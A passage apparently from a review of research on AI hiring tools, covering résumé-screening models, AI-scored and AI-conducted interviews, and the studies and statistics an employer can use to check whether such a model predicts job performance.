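Much of the model's advantage came from weighting a small number of facts better than recruiters did. A simple linear formula could recover 70% to 90% of the productivity benefit, though Cowgill suggests that finding the right weights may have required building the complicated model first. He also warns against judging a model's effect on a group by its weights, because a model that lowers the scores of inexperienced applicants can still help them if recruiters marked them down more.

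This experiment is strong evidence that a model trained on past offers can find good people whom recruiters miss. It shows less clearly how much better those people were at the job. The reported rates imply only about 40 additional hires (400 guaranteed interviews × 30% × 37% × 87%). Even a simple average for 40 people has a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, so the true productivity advantage could be small.

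The evidence for the theory is weaker still. Cowgill reports that the benefits came mainly from applicants whom recruiters had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But in his unfinished draft, the sections on the role of noise and on differences between groups of applicants contain only headings. The experiment also covers only one job at one location, where the company would hire anyone who met its standard. An employer with eight vacancies could not simply hire the model's candidates in addition to its own.

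### Learning from interviews instead of imitating recruiters

At the Fortune 500 firm that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters read résumés, and other employees then interviewed the applicants the recruiters had picked. The standard model learned from the results of those interviews to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, so it could learn which of the recruiters' picks were hired.

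Li and colleagues also built an exploring model, which used the upper confidence bound method. It added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants with characteristics that were rare in its training data. Both models started with applications from 2016 and 2017, then chose from the 39,947 that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated each model's training data with the results for those it had chosen and the firm had also interviewed.

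| Who chose the interviewees | Hired after interview | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models would have roughly tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire. The standard model would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model would have more than doubled it. The firm never ran either model, so Li and colleagues estimated the hire rates by reweighting the results of people the firm had interviewed. Reweighting suits résumé screening better than later stages of hiring.

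A comparison limited to people who were interviewed supports the estimates without any reweighting. Li and colleagues compared the quarter ranked highest by the standard model with the quarter ranked highest by a model that imitated recruiters. Of the people who were only in the standard model's top quarter, 18% were hired, compared with 7% of those who were only in the imitation model's. The two models had similar data and methods but different training labels, so this is direct evidence that employers do better when they learn from what happened after a decision than from the decision itself.

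Their other check is less convincing. It covers applicants who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient screener. Among these applicants, 8.5% of those with high scores from the standard model were hired, compared with 5.6% of those with low scores. The standard errors are large enough that chance could easily explain the difference.

### Why the exploring model chose different people

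Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them in the data and partly because other facts in their applications were less common. The bonus is meant to make up for any weaker early choices by improving later predictions, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned much in 16 months. The exploring model's immediate results are still encouraging, because it chose many people whom the standard model would have passed over, and their interview results were nearly as good.

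The researchers used simulations to test for longer-term benefits. When they made one group's applicants steadily more successful, the exploring model detected the improvement sooner than the standard one because it was already choosing more people from that group. When they made a group less successful, the exploring model chose far fewer of its applicants, so the bonus does not guarantee any group a fixed share of interviews.

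Li and colleagues tested a quota that required the standard model's choices to match the make-up of the applicant pool. The estimated hire rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They think this happened because they enforced the quota within each batch of 100 applicants. The model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, even if one batch contained several strong candidates and the next had none. A quota applied over a longer period might do better.

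### Better by whose standard?

In this study, "quality" mainly means being hired. The models were better than the recruiters at predicting what the firm's interviewers and hiring teams would decide. But the study can't show that the models choose better than the hiring teams, because it judges the models by those teams' decisions. The teams graded candidates on technical skills, communication and cultural fit before voting on an offer. If their idea of cultural fit had little to do with the work, a model could still raise the hire rate by finding more people who matched it.

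The firm's performance ratings can't settle the question because they exist for only 296 people in the training data. The analysis of top ratings covers 180 workers, and about 13% of rated workers received the top rating, so the results depend on roughly two dozen people. The model that imitated recruiters has a negative relationship with top ratings (coefficient −0.28, standard error 0.12), while its negative relationship with promotion is small enough to be chance.

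The standard model's scores had slightly positive relationships with top ratings and promotions, but neither was clearly different from zero. A version trained on offers instead of hires predicted top ratings (0.17, with a standard error of 0.08) but not promotions. For the exploring model, the version trained on hires was the one that predicted promotions. With so few workers and so many combinations of model and outcome, these mixed results are weak evidence that any of the models finds better employees.

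Because these workers are so few and may be highly selected, Li and colleagues conclude only that they see no evidence that recruiters give up a higher hire rate to get better performers. They also acknowledge that managers' biases may affect performance evaluations as well as offers and hires. Without an objective measure of quality, they interpret their results as showing whether a model can improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards.

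## Do AI-scored interviews and AI résumé screeners predict job performance?

Li and colleagues could judge their résumé models only by the decisions of the firm's own hiring teams. Research on newer hiring tools, which score recorded interviews, conduct interviews by voice, or use a language model to read résumés, has much the same limitation. Most studies measure how well the AI agrees with human raters, or whether the applicants it favours later get hired. One large experiment followed people into their jobs, but the AI in it only asked the interview questions.

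### Agreement with human raters

In a recorded interview, applicants answer set questions on video or audio with no interviewer present, and a person or a program scores the answers later. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial scoring tool from a platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used. The tool was trained on data from over 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts for qualities such as communication and adaptability.

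The tool transcribes an applicant's answers, extracts features from the text with RoBERTa, an older language model, and predicts the 0-to-5 rating the experts would have given. It doesn't use the applicant's face, voice or résumé. Its training labels are interview scores, not measures of later job performance.

Avery and colleagues used it to score 1,019 applicants for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. Each applicant had answered five questions. Four professional recruiters scored the same interviews with the same rating guide, and the tool's scores correlated .43 with theirs.

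The recruiters agreed with one another more than they agreed with the tool. When all four scored the same 100 applicants, their scores correlated .66. A perfect measure of their shared opinion would therefore correlate only about .81 with any one recruiter's scores, so noise in those scores explains only part of the tool's low agreement with them. The rest could come from errors by the tool or from a real difference in what it scores highly. The recruiters had also watched or listened to the applicants, while the tool had only transcripts.

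The tool and the recruiters favoured different applicants. On average, the tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower, a gap that could be due to chance. Men made up 48% of the tool's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters'. Applicants from underrepresented racial minorities, most of them Black or Hispanic, made up 37% of the tool's top quarter and 30% of the recruiters'. These differences matter to an employer concerned about adverse impact, but they don't show whose top quarter contained the better workers.

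Other studies have found closer agreement. Hickman and colleagues (2022) found that machine scoring of video interviews can be about as reliable as human scoring, according to *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). But a reliable score can still be a poor predictor of job performance.

Agreement also depends on how hard the question is. It is easier to tell whether someone knows a programming language than to rate their adaptability out of five. Aka and colleagues asked a senior software developer to read 60 interview transcripts and decide whether each candidate had shown any skill in each of three technologies. The developer agreed with the AI on 96% of the 180 judgements.

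Zhao and Wei describe a 2025 study that found limited agreement between GPT-4's and recruiters' ratings of real applicants' résumés. Changing the prompt improved some of the correlations but did not make the model's ratings interchangeable with the recruiters'. Agreement with recruiters is only a rough measure of validity, so this is weak evidence against the model.

### Who gets hired later

Avery and colleagues also looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year after they had applied, and found profiles for around 80% of them. The table shows the study's regression results converted into correlations.

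| Outcome after about a year | Correlation with AI score | Correlation with recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Has a new job or role | .14 | .08 |
| Has moved from unemployment into work | .16 | .02 |
| Holds a senior job title | .12 | −.02 |

The AI scores predicted every outcome better than the recruiters' scores did. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. When Avery and colleagues put both scores into one regression, the recruiters' score added almost no predictive power.

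The lead is less certain than it looks in the table. In the joint regressions, the difference between the two scores falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance for new jobs and for moves out of unemployment. It is clear only for senior titles, an outcome the researchers had not included in their registered plan. Some applicants may also have held a senior title before they recorded an interview, although the result held when the researchers controlled for years of experience.

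The study suggests that the recruiters did worse partly because their first impressions affected their later ratings. They rated each answer separately, as good practice requires, but their scores for later answers still correlated above .80 with their score for the first, compared with .49 to .56 for the tool. Adding the later answers steadily improved the tool's predictions of who would get a new job but hardly improved the recruiters'. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the day, and scores from late in the day predicted new jobs less well.

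None of this measures job performance. Another employer decides whether someone gets a new job, probably after an interview. If articulate people score higher with the tool and also do better in the next interview, the tool's scores will predict who gets a new job even if articulate people are no better at the work.

Whether someone gets a new job also depends on how hard they are looking. Aka and colleagues found this when they checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles five months after inviting them to an AI interview. Of those who took the interview and failed, 21% reported a new job, compared with 16% of those who never took it. Those who failed had not shown special talent, but they had been willing to spend half an hour or more on an application.

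### AI reports and final interviews

Aka and colleagues studied an AI that interviews job candidates and rates them. The company micro1 built it for its recruitment platform, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company. Candidates talk to the AI for 30 to 40 minutes and, for technical jobs, do a short coding task. It asks follow-up questions about each skill the job requires, then gives the recruiter a report with a rating for each skill and an overall score from 0 to 100.

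In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of engineering job completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the interview report as well as the résumé, or to one who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. Hiring managers then interviewed the 140 finalists from both shortlists without knowing which recruiter had picked them. They passed 46% of the finalists whose recruiter had seen the report and 29% of the others. If the report made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

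A later experiment tested the AI interview in a live recruitment drive with 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering post. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from the applicants invited to an AI interview and 35 from the rest. In the AI group, 19 finalists passed (about 54%), compared with 12 in the other group (34%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, though adjusting for the candidates' characteristics strengthens the evidence.

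The AI report probably helps because résumés are poor evidence of skill. Of the people who completed the AI interview in the live drive, 21% received the lowest possible rating on at least one of three required technologies despite listing it on their résumé. The report improved predictions most for applicants with short track records. In the platform's past data on junior candidates, a model using conventional information ranked someone who passed the final interview above someone who failed it 62% of the time. Adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For more senior candidates, the figure rose from 78% to 86%.

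All these comparisons use a hiring manager's decision as the outcome, as Li and colleagues' study does, and Aka and colleagues state that they have no data on retention or productivity after hiring. There is some reason to expect that the report also helps recruiters find better engineers, because an interview that checks whether someone can use a programming language is partly a job knowledge test, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that such tests have an average validity of .40. But the AI interview could predict performance better or worse than the average job knowledge test, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

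### Applicants who don't finish

A score can help an employer choose only among applicants who complete the interview. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to be invited to a recorded interview, a live interview over Zoom, or a link they could click to confirm their interest. 40% completed the recorded interview, 68% took part in the live one, and 85% clicked the link. In Aka and colleagues' live hiring drive, 25% completed the AI interview.

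Even among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link but only 44% completed the recorded interview. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. Applicants who knew that an AI would score them were only slightly less likely to finish than those who expected a human scorer, and that difference could be chance. The recorded format therefore seems to put people off more than the AI does. In a separate survey, people who imagined receiving an invitation to a recorded interview thought the process was less fair than a live interview and expected more competition.

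Automated interviews can make up for these losses because they are cheap enough to offer to everyone. Suppose the benefits office invites all 200 of its applicants to a recorded interview and 40% complete it, so that it fills its eight posts from 80 people. If it instead invites 40 applicants to a live structured interview and 68% attend, it chooses from about 27. By the same formula as before, the expected gain in performance is

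recorded interview: 1.75 × validity

live interview: 1.17 × .42 = 0.49 standard deviations

The recorded interview matches the live one if its scores have a validity of at least .28. At a 25% completion rate, the office would choose from 50 people and need a validity of .32. Both figures assume that people who drop out are as good as those who stay, and that the office picks its 40 live interviewees at random. If its résumé screening has any value, the recorded interview needs a higher validity. None of the studies so far reports a validity for AI interview scores to compare with these thresholds.

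### AI as the interviewer

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) ran an experiment with applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines and followed them into work. The recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, received 70,884 applications and, according to Zhao and Wei, randomised 67,056 of them. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some spoke to an AI voice agent, and some could choose. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants whom the researchers assigned directly to a human or an AI.

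The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, who could adapt their follow-up questions to each applicant. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test result and made the hiring decision, so the experiment did not test AI scoring.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants the AI had interviewed and 8.70% of those a human had interviewed, a relative difference of 12%. The share of applicants who started the job was 18% higher in the AI group, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse.

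The increases in starts and retention are partly due to the increase in offers, because they count every applicant. A firm that makes more offers will have more people still at work a month later even if it chooses no better. Comparing only people who accepted an offer is a fairer test of selection. Among them, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely both to start the job and to still be employed after a month.

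The recruiters could have been more lenient towards applicants interviewed by the AI. They gave these applicants fewer low scores and more medium ones, and they knew which interviews they had conducted themselves. But leniency alone should have let in weaker people who were less likely to stay in the job, and the people hired after AI interviews were more likely to stay.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. Its interviews were somewhat more likely to cover the required topics (42% against 39%), and applicants' answers had more of the features that were associated with job offers after human-led interviews. When the AI had done the interview, recruiters had not met the applicant, and they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from relying more on the test.

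The 2026 version adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Zhao and Wei note that only some hires had performance records, and that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months. Those records showed no statistically significant or economically meaningful difference between the groups. Making 12% more offers while new staff performed as well as before would be a good result for the firm. But a comparison of averages among people who got the job doesn't show that any interview score predicts who will perform well.

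Jabarian told Chicago Booth that the hires did well in jobs that involve dealing with people, so the AI had not favored applicants with weak people skills. He thinks voice AI is currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. The experiment covers one firm and one type of work, and a month is a short time to judge a hire. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. The firm had no part in the analysis, but Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended.

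When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. The choice therefore provides information about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research suggesting that offering this choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

### Which résumé shows the better qualifications?

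Employers can also ask a general-purpose language model to read résumés without training it on past hiring decisions. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues tested whether such models can recognise the stronger applicant. For each of 186 real job advertisements, they used AI to write a résumé that met every requirement. They made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications. Each model saw two versions and could pick one or decline to choose.

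The table shows how often nine models picked the better-qualified applicant. In each range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the higher figure is for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% |
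| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most of the errors were refusals to choose. GPT-5 picked the weaker applicant in about one in ten of the pairs it got wrong and declined to choose in the rest. The smallest Llama model was the exception, since about two thirds of its errors were wrong picks.

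The researchers also gave the models pairs with equal qualifications that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The right answer was to decline to choose, but most models picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs. When they had to choose, several picked White men least often, while GPT-5 picked all groups at nearly equal rates.

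Scores fell by an average of 9 percentage points when Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that real people had posted on Reddit. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 fell from 94% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 97% to 92%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### From better qualifications to better work

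Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model predicts job performance. The researchers defined the better applicant as the one with more of the qualifications in the advertisement, and none of these applicants ever did the job. Suppose that among the benefits office's applicants, the number of listed qualifications correlates .10 with later performance. A model that always prefers the applicant with more qualifications would score 100% on the test, but by Dunlap's formula, the applicant it preferred would be the better worker about 53% of the time.

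Castleman and colleagues describe good results as necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring. Whether they are necessary depends on whether the advertised requirements affect job performance. If the office asks for a degree that doesn't help with front-desk work, a model that ignores degrees will fail some of the pairs but predict performance no worse.

The constructed pairs also leave out the hardest part of screening, which is weighing one qualification against another, because one résumé in each pair contains everything in the other and something more. Real applicants are rarely so easy to compare. Ana might have two years' experience at a help desk and no degree, while another applicant has a degree and has never dealt with the public. To choose between them, a screener needs to know how much each qualification matters for the work, and the advertisement doesn't contain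 that information. A language model may have learned something relevant from its training text, but an employer can't tell how reliable that knowledge is without comparing the model's choices with job performance.

A model that reads only the résumé also can't check whether it is true. Some engineers in Aka and colleagues' study would have looked fully qualified to any résumé screener but couldn't correctly answer a single interview question about a skill they had listed.

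### When the same applicant gets different scores

A valid score should depend on what an applicant can do, not on how the résumé presents it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested this with 102 invented applicants for 17 occupations. They used five versions of each applicant's résumé: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a document. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts.

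Six small open models scored each résumé separately. The most accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger applicant the higher score in 78% of pairs, and the second most accurate, Mistral 7B, did so in 64%. When Chen and Xiao changed the presentation, Llama's ranking of the two applicants changed in 30% of comparisons. The rankings of the other five models changed in 29% to 46% of comparisons, including 41% for Mistral.

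These figures probably overstate how often a model switched from one applicant to the other, because they also count changes between a tie and a preference. In some pairs the applicants were equally qualified, so a switch does little harm. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3.5 mini and Gemma 2 2B, all far smaller than the leading commercial models, which Chen and Xiao did not test. The results are a reason for caution about cheap screening tools built on small models, but they are weak evidence of what the best current models would do.

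AI résumé screeners can give the same CV different scores. In its July 2026 report *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International describes testing two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February. The group created ten identical job listings and applied to each with the same CV. For a legal officer post, Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Two of the ten identical applicants would have failed with a cut-off of 6, which the group used in a later round. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of ten identical applicants for a technologist post the same score of 28%.

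Both platforms gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description, despite obvious gaps. One CV had placeholder text instead of the applicant's degree. Privacy International suggests that the platforms may have rewarded matching keywords. An employer that screens this way would favour applicants who copy the advertisement, even if they know nothing about the work.

Talenteria's AI video interviews showed similar variation. When the group gave the same scripted answers in repeated sessions, the scores for the legal officer post ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. In some sessions the interviewer repeated a question or failed to ask the next one.

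Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since updated its AI models and scoring, so some results might not apply to the current product. It also now lets recruiters override the score. According to Privacy International, the platform has moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5. Manatal did not respond. The trials used two jobs and free trial accounts, so they show that such variation occurs but not how common it is.

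Screening by AI agents may add another source of variation. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) tested résumé screening in which a candidate's AI agent exchanges messages with an employer's agent. This procedure selected different applications than a single reading of the résumé did, and some of its selections changed when the researchers ran it again. The résumés were artificial and had no job outcomes attached, so the researchers could not determine which procedure was more accurate.

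Human raters are inconsistent too, but it is much cheaper to have an AI score each résumé several times and average the results than to have people do the same. Averaging won't remove a consistent preference for résumés that repeat the wording of the job advertisement.

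## How can an employer test whether a hiring model works?

The studies of AI interviews and résumé screeners don't give an employer a validity figure for the tool it is considering buying, and many employers don't ask for one. According to *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, a guide for human resources chiefs, organisations often lack the expertise to vet AI tools, so they trust the vendor and copy other organisations.

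The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), covers how to gather evidence that a hiring method works. The American Psychological Association approved it as its official statement on employee selection testing. In January 2023, SIOP added recommendations on AI-based assessments, which appear in its *Recent Statements* and apply the same standards to AI tools as to other employment tests. Under these recommendations, scores should predict job performance, stay consistent when someone is reassessed, be fair to different groups and clearly relate to the job. Developers should also document their choices well enough for others to check them.

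### A validation study, step by step

Suppose a vendor offers the benefits office a model that reads résumés and scores applicants from 0 to 100. The strongest test of those scores is a predictive study in which the office doesn't use them to decide whom to hire.

The office starts by analysing the job. It watches experienced desk staff and asks them which tasks matter most and which mistakes do the most harm. It might find that the work is mainly explaining decisions to claimants and processing forms correctly. It then chooses the criterion, such as the average of two supervisors' ratings six months after someone starts, and writes it down before anyone sees a result, because testing several outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. If the office tested a model with no predictive value against five unrelated outcomes, it would have a 1 − .95⁵, or 23%, chance of finding at least one correlation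 that was statistically significant at the .05 level.

Using two supervisors also lets the office estimate how reliable its ratings are. Sackett and colleagues recommend using a local estimate like this when one is available, or an average of several estimates if they are equally credible.

The office also has to keep the model's version, instructions and answer format constant. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended partly on which came first. A good result for one set-up is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both use the same language model.

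Next, the model scores all 200 applicants, and someone outside the hiring process keeps the scores hidden. Managers hire as they did before. If they saw the scores, they might reject the low scorers, whose performance the office most needs to observe. Supervisors shouldn't see them either, because a high score could influence a rating. The office will still have no performance records for people its managers reject (the selective labels problem), but the scores won't have added to the missing data.

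When the ratings come in, the office correlates them with the scores, leaving out anyone whose records the vendor used for training. It should report the raw correlation before any corrected one. Sackett and colleagues advise that the higher of two reliability estimates is the cautious choice, because it gives a smaller correction. They also warn against calculating U, which is used to correct for range restriction, from the share of applicants hired, because the result is correct only if the employer hired on that score alone. Without a sound value of U, the office should skip the range restriction correction.

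### How many people the study needs

A study can easily be too small to detect a useful model. The usual planning standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the model really does predict performance. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

where artanh(r) is ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The r is the correlation the study would find if it had unlimited data of the same kind. The formula gives 43 people for an r of .42, 194 for .20 and 347 for .15. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people.

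A study of structured interviews needs more than the 43 people implied by their average validity of .42, because noisy ratings and a narrower range of scores will lower the correlation it finds. The table shows how this changes the number of people needed, calculated from unrounded correlations.

| Data in the study | Correlation if validity is .42 | People needed | Correlation if validity is .19 | People needed |
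|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect performance measure, full range of scores | .42 | 43 | .19 | 216 |
| Ratings with a reliability of .60, full range of scores | .33 | 72 | .15 | 361 |
| The same ratings, but only the top half by score were hired | .21 | 179 | .09 | about 970 |

An employer can improve the test's statistical power by collecting two ratings per person or by keeping the scores out of the hiring decision. Correcting the correlation afterwards doesn't recover lost power, because the corrections increase the standard error as well as the correlation.

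A statistically significant result can still be very imprecise. In a sample of 43 people, a correlation of .42 has a 95% confidence interval from about .14 to .64, a range that includes both poor and excellent predictors.

The benefits office hires eight people at a time, so it would need six rounds of recruitment to reach 43 people and 25 to reach 194. The vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

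### What a smaller employer can do instead

The office could get a faster answer from a concurrent study, which uses current staff. To test a résumé model, it should use the résumés staff submitted when they applied, since newer ones would include experience gained in the job. Knowledge tests have a similar problem because staff learn much of what they know after they are hired. A test that separates experienced staff from new ones may therefore be of little use for assessing applicants. The office also can't learn from old résumés how the model handles current applicants, many of whom now write theirs with AI.

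Range restriction is usually small in concurrent studies, but Sackett and colleagues describe an exception in which an employer replaces one vendor's test with a similar one, then validates the new test on staff hired with the old one. The same thing happens when a vendor trains a model on an employer's interview scores and tests it on people hired through those interviews. If the old and new scores correlate .70 or more, the restriction can be large enough to matter.

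For content-based evidence, experts compare the assessment with the job analysis and judge whether it covers the work, which requires no performance records. This method suits exercises such as processing a mock benefits claim, or interview questions about distressed claimants. It can justify an assessment's content, but it doesn't give a validity figure, and it is a poor defence of a model that weighs thousands of résumé words in ways nobody can relate to a task. Even if the questions in an AI interview are plainly job-related, the employer needs separate evidence for the scoring of the answers.

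The office could also reasonably use evidence from another employer's study if the jobs involve the same main tasks, the applicants are similar, and the tool is the same version with the same settings. A vendor that builds a separate model for each client can't offer this kind of evidence.

For established methods, an employer can combine published averages with its own data. Sackett and colleagues point to a 2007 paper by Newman and colleagues on doing this with Bayesian statistics. Suppose the office studies its structured interview with 42 people and gets a corrected validity of only .13, with a standard error of .20. Published validities average .42, with a standard deviation of .19. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives

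(.42 / .19² + .13 / .20²) / (1 / .19² + 1 / .20²) = .28

The office shouldn't abandon its interview because of one small study, but it should expect lower validity than the average. It has no such average to start from for an AI résumé score, because there is no comparable body of validity studies. Sackett and colleagues say they are eager to see such evidence on newer, AI-based methods. Until it exists, an employer that applies the .42 to an AI-scored interview is assuming what it is trying to find out.

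Small employers can pool their data to get a large enough sample. For example, 28 benefits offices with eight new staff each would have 224 people in total. Researchers would need to check that the jobs match and that staff have been in them for similar periods. They would then subtract each office's average score and average rating from its employees' scores and ratings, so that a lenient supervisor in one office doesn't distort the result. This adjustment loses some information, but 224 people are still enough to detect a correlation of .20. Vendors are well placed to organise such studies because they have many clients hiring for the same job.

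### What to compare the model with

A model that predicts performance may still not be worth using if it adds little to the employer's existing selection methods. Suppose the employer's structured interview has a validity of .42, the model has a validity of .30, and their scores correlate at .30. Combining the scores with the best weights gives a validity of .46. Hiring the top 20% of applicants on the combined score would raise average performance by 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for the interview alone. Whether the extra 0.05 standard deviations is worth paying for depends on the model's price and the number of hires.

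Comparisons like these need far more data than a test of one score. The table assumes ratings with a reliability of .60 and no range restriction.

| What the office wants to know | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Whether the interview predicts performance | 72 |
| Whether the model predicts performance | 144 |
| Whether the model adds anything to the interview | about 350 |
| Whether the interview predicts better than the model | about 1,100 |

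A vendor whose study has 150 people can therefore show that its model works to some degree, but probably not that it improves on a good interview. If an employer already combines several methods, the model has to predict performance even better to be an improvement. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every possible combination of five common methods, including each on its own, and the average was .47.

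The right comparison also depends on where in the process the office uses the model. If the model cuts 200 applicants to 40, it replaces a recruiter's reading of the résumés, so the office should compare it with the recruiter's choices and with a simple rule. The rule, fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, might give one point each for experience with the public, experience with forms and a relevant qualification. In Cowgill's experiment with software engineers, a simple linear formula could recover most of the model's productivity benefit. If the simple rule predicts about as well as the vendor's model, the office can save the money and explain its decisions more easily.

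An employer with many vacancies can also run an experiment, filling a random half of them with the model's help and the rest without it. Even if scores correlate with performance, managers may ignore or override them, so the experiment tests whether giving managers the scores improves hiring. Detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations in measured performance requires about 390 hires in each half.

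### Prediction errors by group

The office should also check whether the model's predictions are equally accurate for different groups. Suppose women who score 60 later receive an average rating of 4.0, and men who score 60 receive 3.7. A single prediction of about 3.85 for everyone with that score is too low for the women and too high for the men. If the office hires by score, it will turn down some women who would have done better than men it hires.

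To test for this, an analyst fits one line relating scores to performance for everyone, then checks whether either group's performance tends to fall above or below it. The analyst should also check whether performance rises equally steeply with the score in each group, since a score can predict performance for one group and barely predict it for another. Detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups' average errors takes about 175 people in each group, so small employers will again need pooled data. The test also can't reveal bias in the supervisors' ratings.

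Changing only the name on a résumé is a quicker test, but it covers less. Roy and colleagues varied names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian caste while keeping qualifications fixed, and found little or no bias in any of the four models. This is good evidence that names alone had little effect, but a model could pass the test and still give too little weight to a kind of experience that is more common in one group.

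### Stability, drift and revalidation

An employer can find some of a model's weaknesses before any new hire starts work by rewording a résumé, changing its layout, swapping the order of two candidates or submitting the same file ten times. The method in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* works with an employer's own job advertisements, so the employer could also build its own pairs of résumés. Someone should read the pairs before the test. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of theirs by hand and removed four with errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the résumé's summary. The models they tested recognised differences in educational credentials slightly more often than differences in soft skills such as curiosity (85% against 81%), so a test built only from degrees and licences could make a model look better than it is.

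Random variation in a model's scores between runs lowers their validity by a predictable amount. If the stable part of the score has a validity of .30, and scores from repeated runs correlate .80, a single run has a validity of .30 × √.80 = .27. Averaging four runs raises it to .29. The variation therefore has a modest effect on the average performance of the people hired, but it can decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off.

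Validity can also change over time (drift). The job may change, applicants may learn what raises their scores, or the vendor may update the model, as Talenteria did within months of Privacy International's tests. The office can keep a fixed set of résumés and rescore them after each update. If the new scores are nearly identical to the old ones, the earlier evidence still applies, but the match must be very close. If the old version had a validity of .30 and the two versions' scores correlate .95, the new version's validity could in principle be anywhere from −.01 to .58. At a correlation of .99, the range is .16 to .43. Values near the ends of these ranges are unlikely, but the office needs new validity evidence after an update that reorders many applicants.

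Once the office starts hiring on the scores, its performance data become harder to interpret. A model with a validity of .30 would correlate about .23 with supervisors' ratings in a study that kept the scores hidden. If the office then hires only the top 20% by score, the correlation among new staff will fall to about .11, even if the model and the job stay the same. An employer could mistake this for a decline in the model's accuracy and abandon a useful model. If the office keeps scoring every applicant, it can use the spread of those scores to correct for the narrower range among the people it hires. It can also test the model directly by filling a few posts without using the score.

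### What each kind of evidence can show

Vendors often report results about something other than job performance. Zhao and Wei propose matching each kind of evaluation to the strongest claim it can support. In their scheme, a better result on a company's past records is evidence about the task tested, but does not prove better hiring or job performance.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
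|---|---|---|
| AUC on past hires | How well the model reproduces past decisions | Whether those decisions were good |
| Agreement with recruiters | Whether the model judges applicants as recruiters do | Whether recruiters choose good workers |
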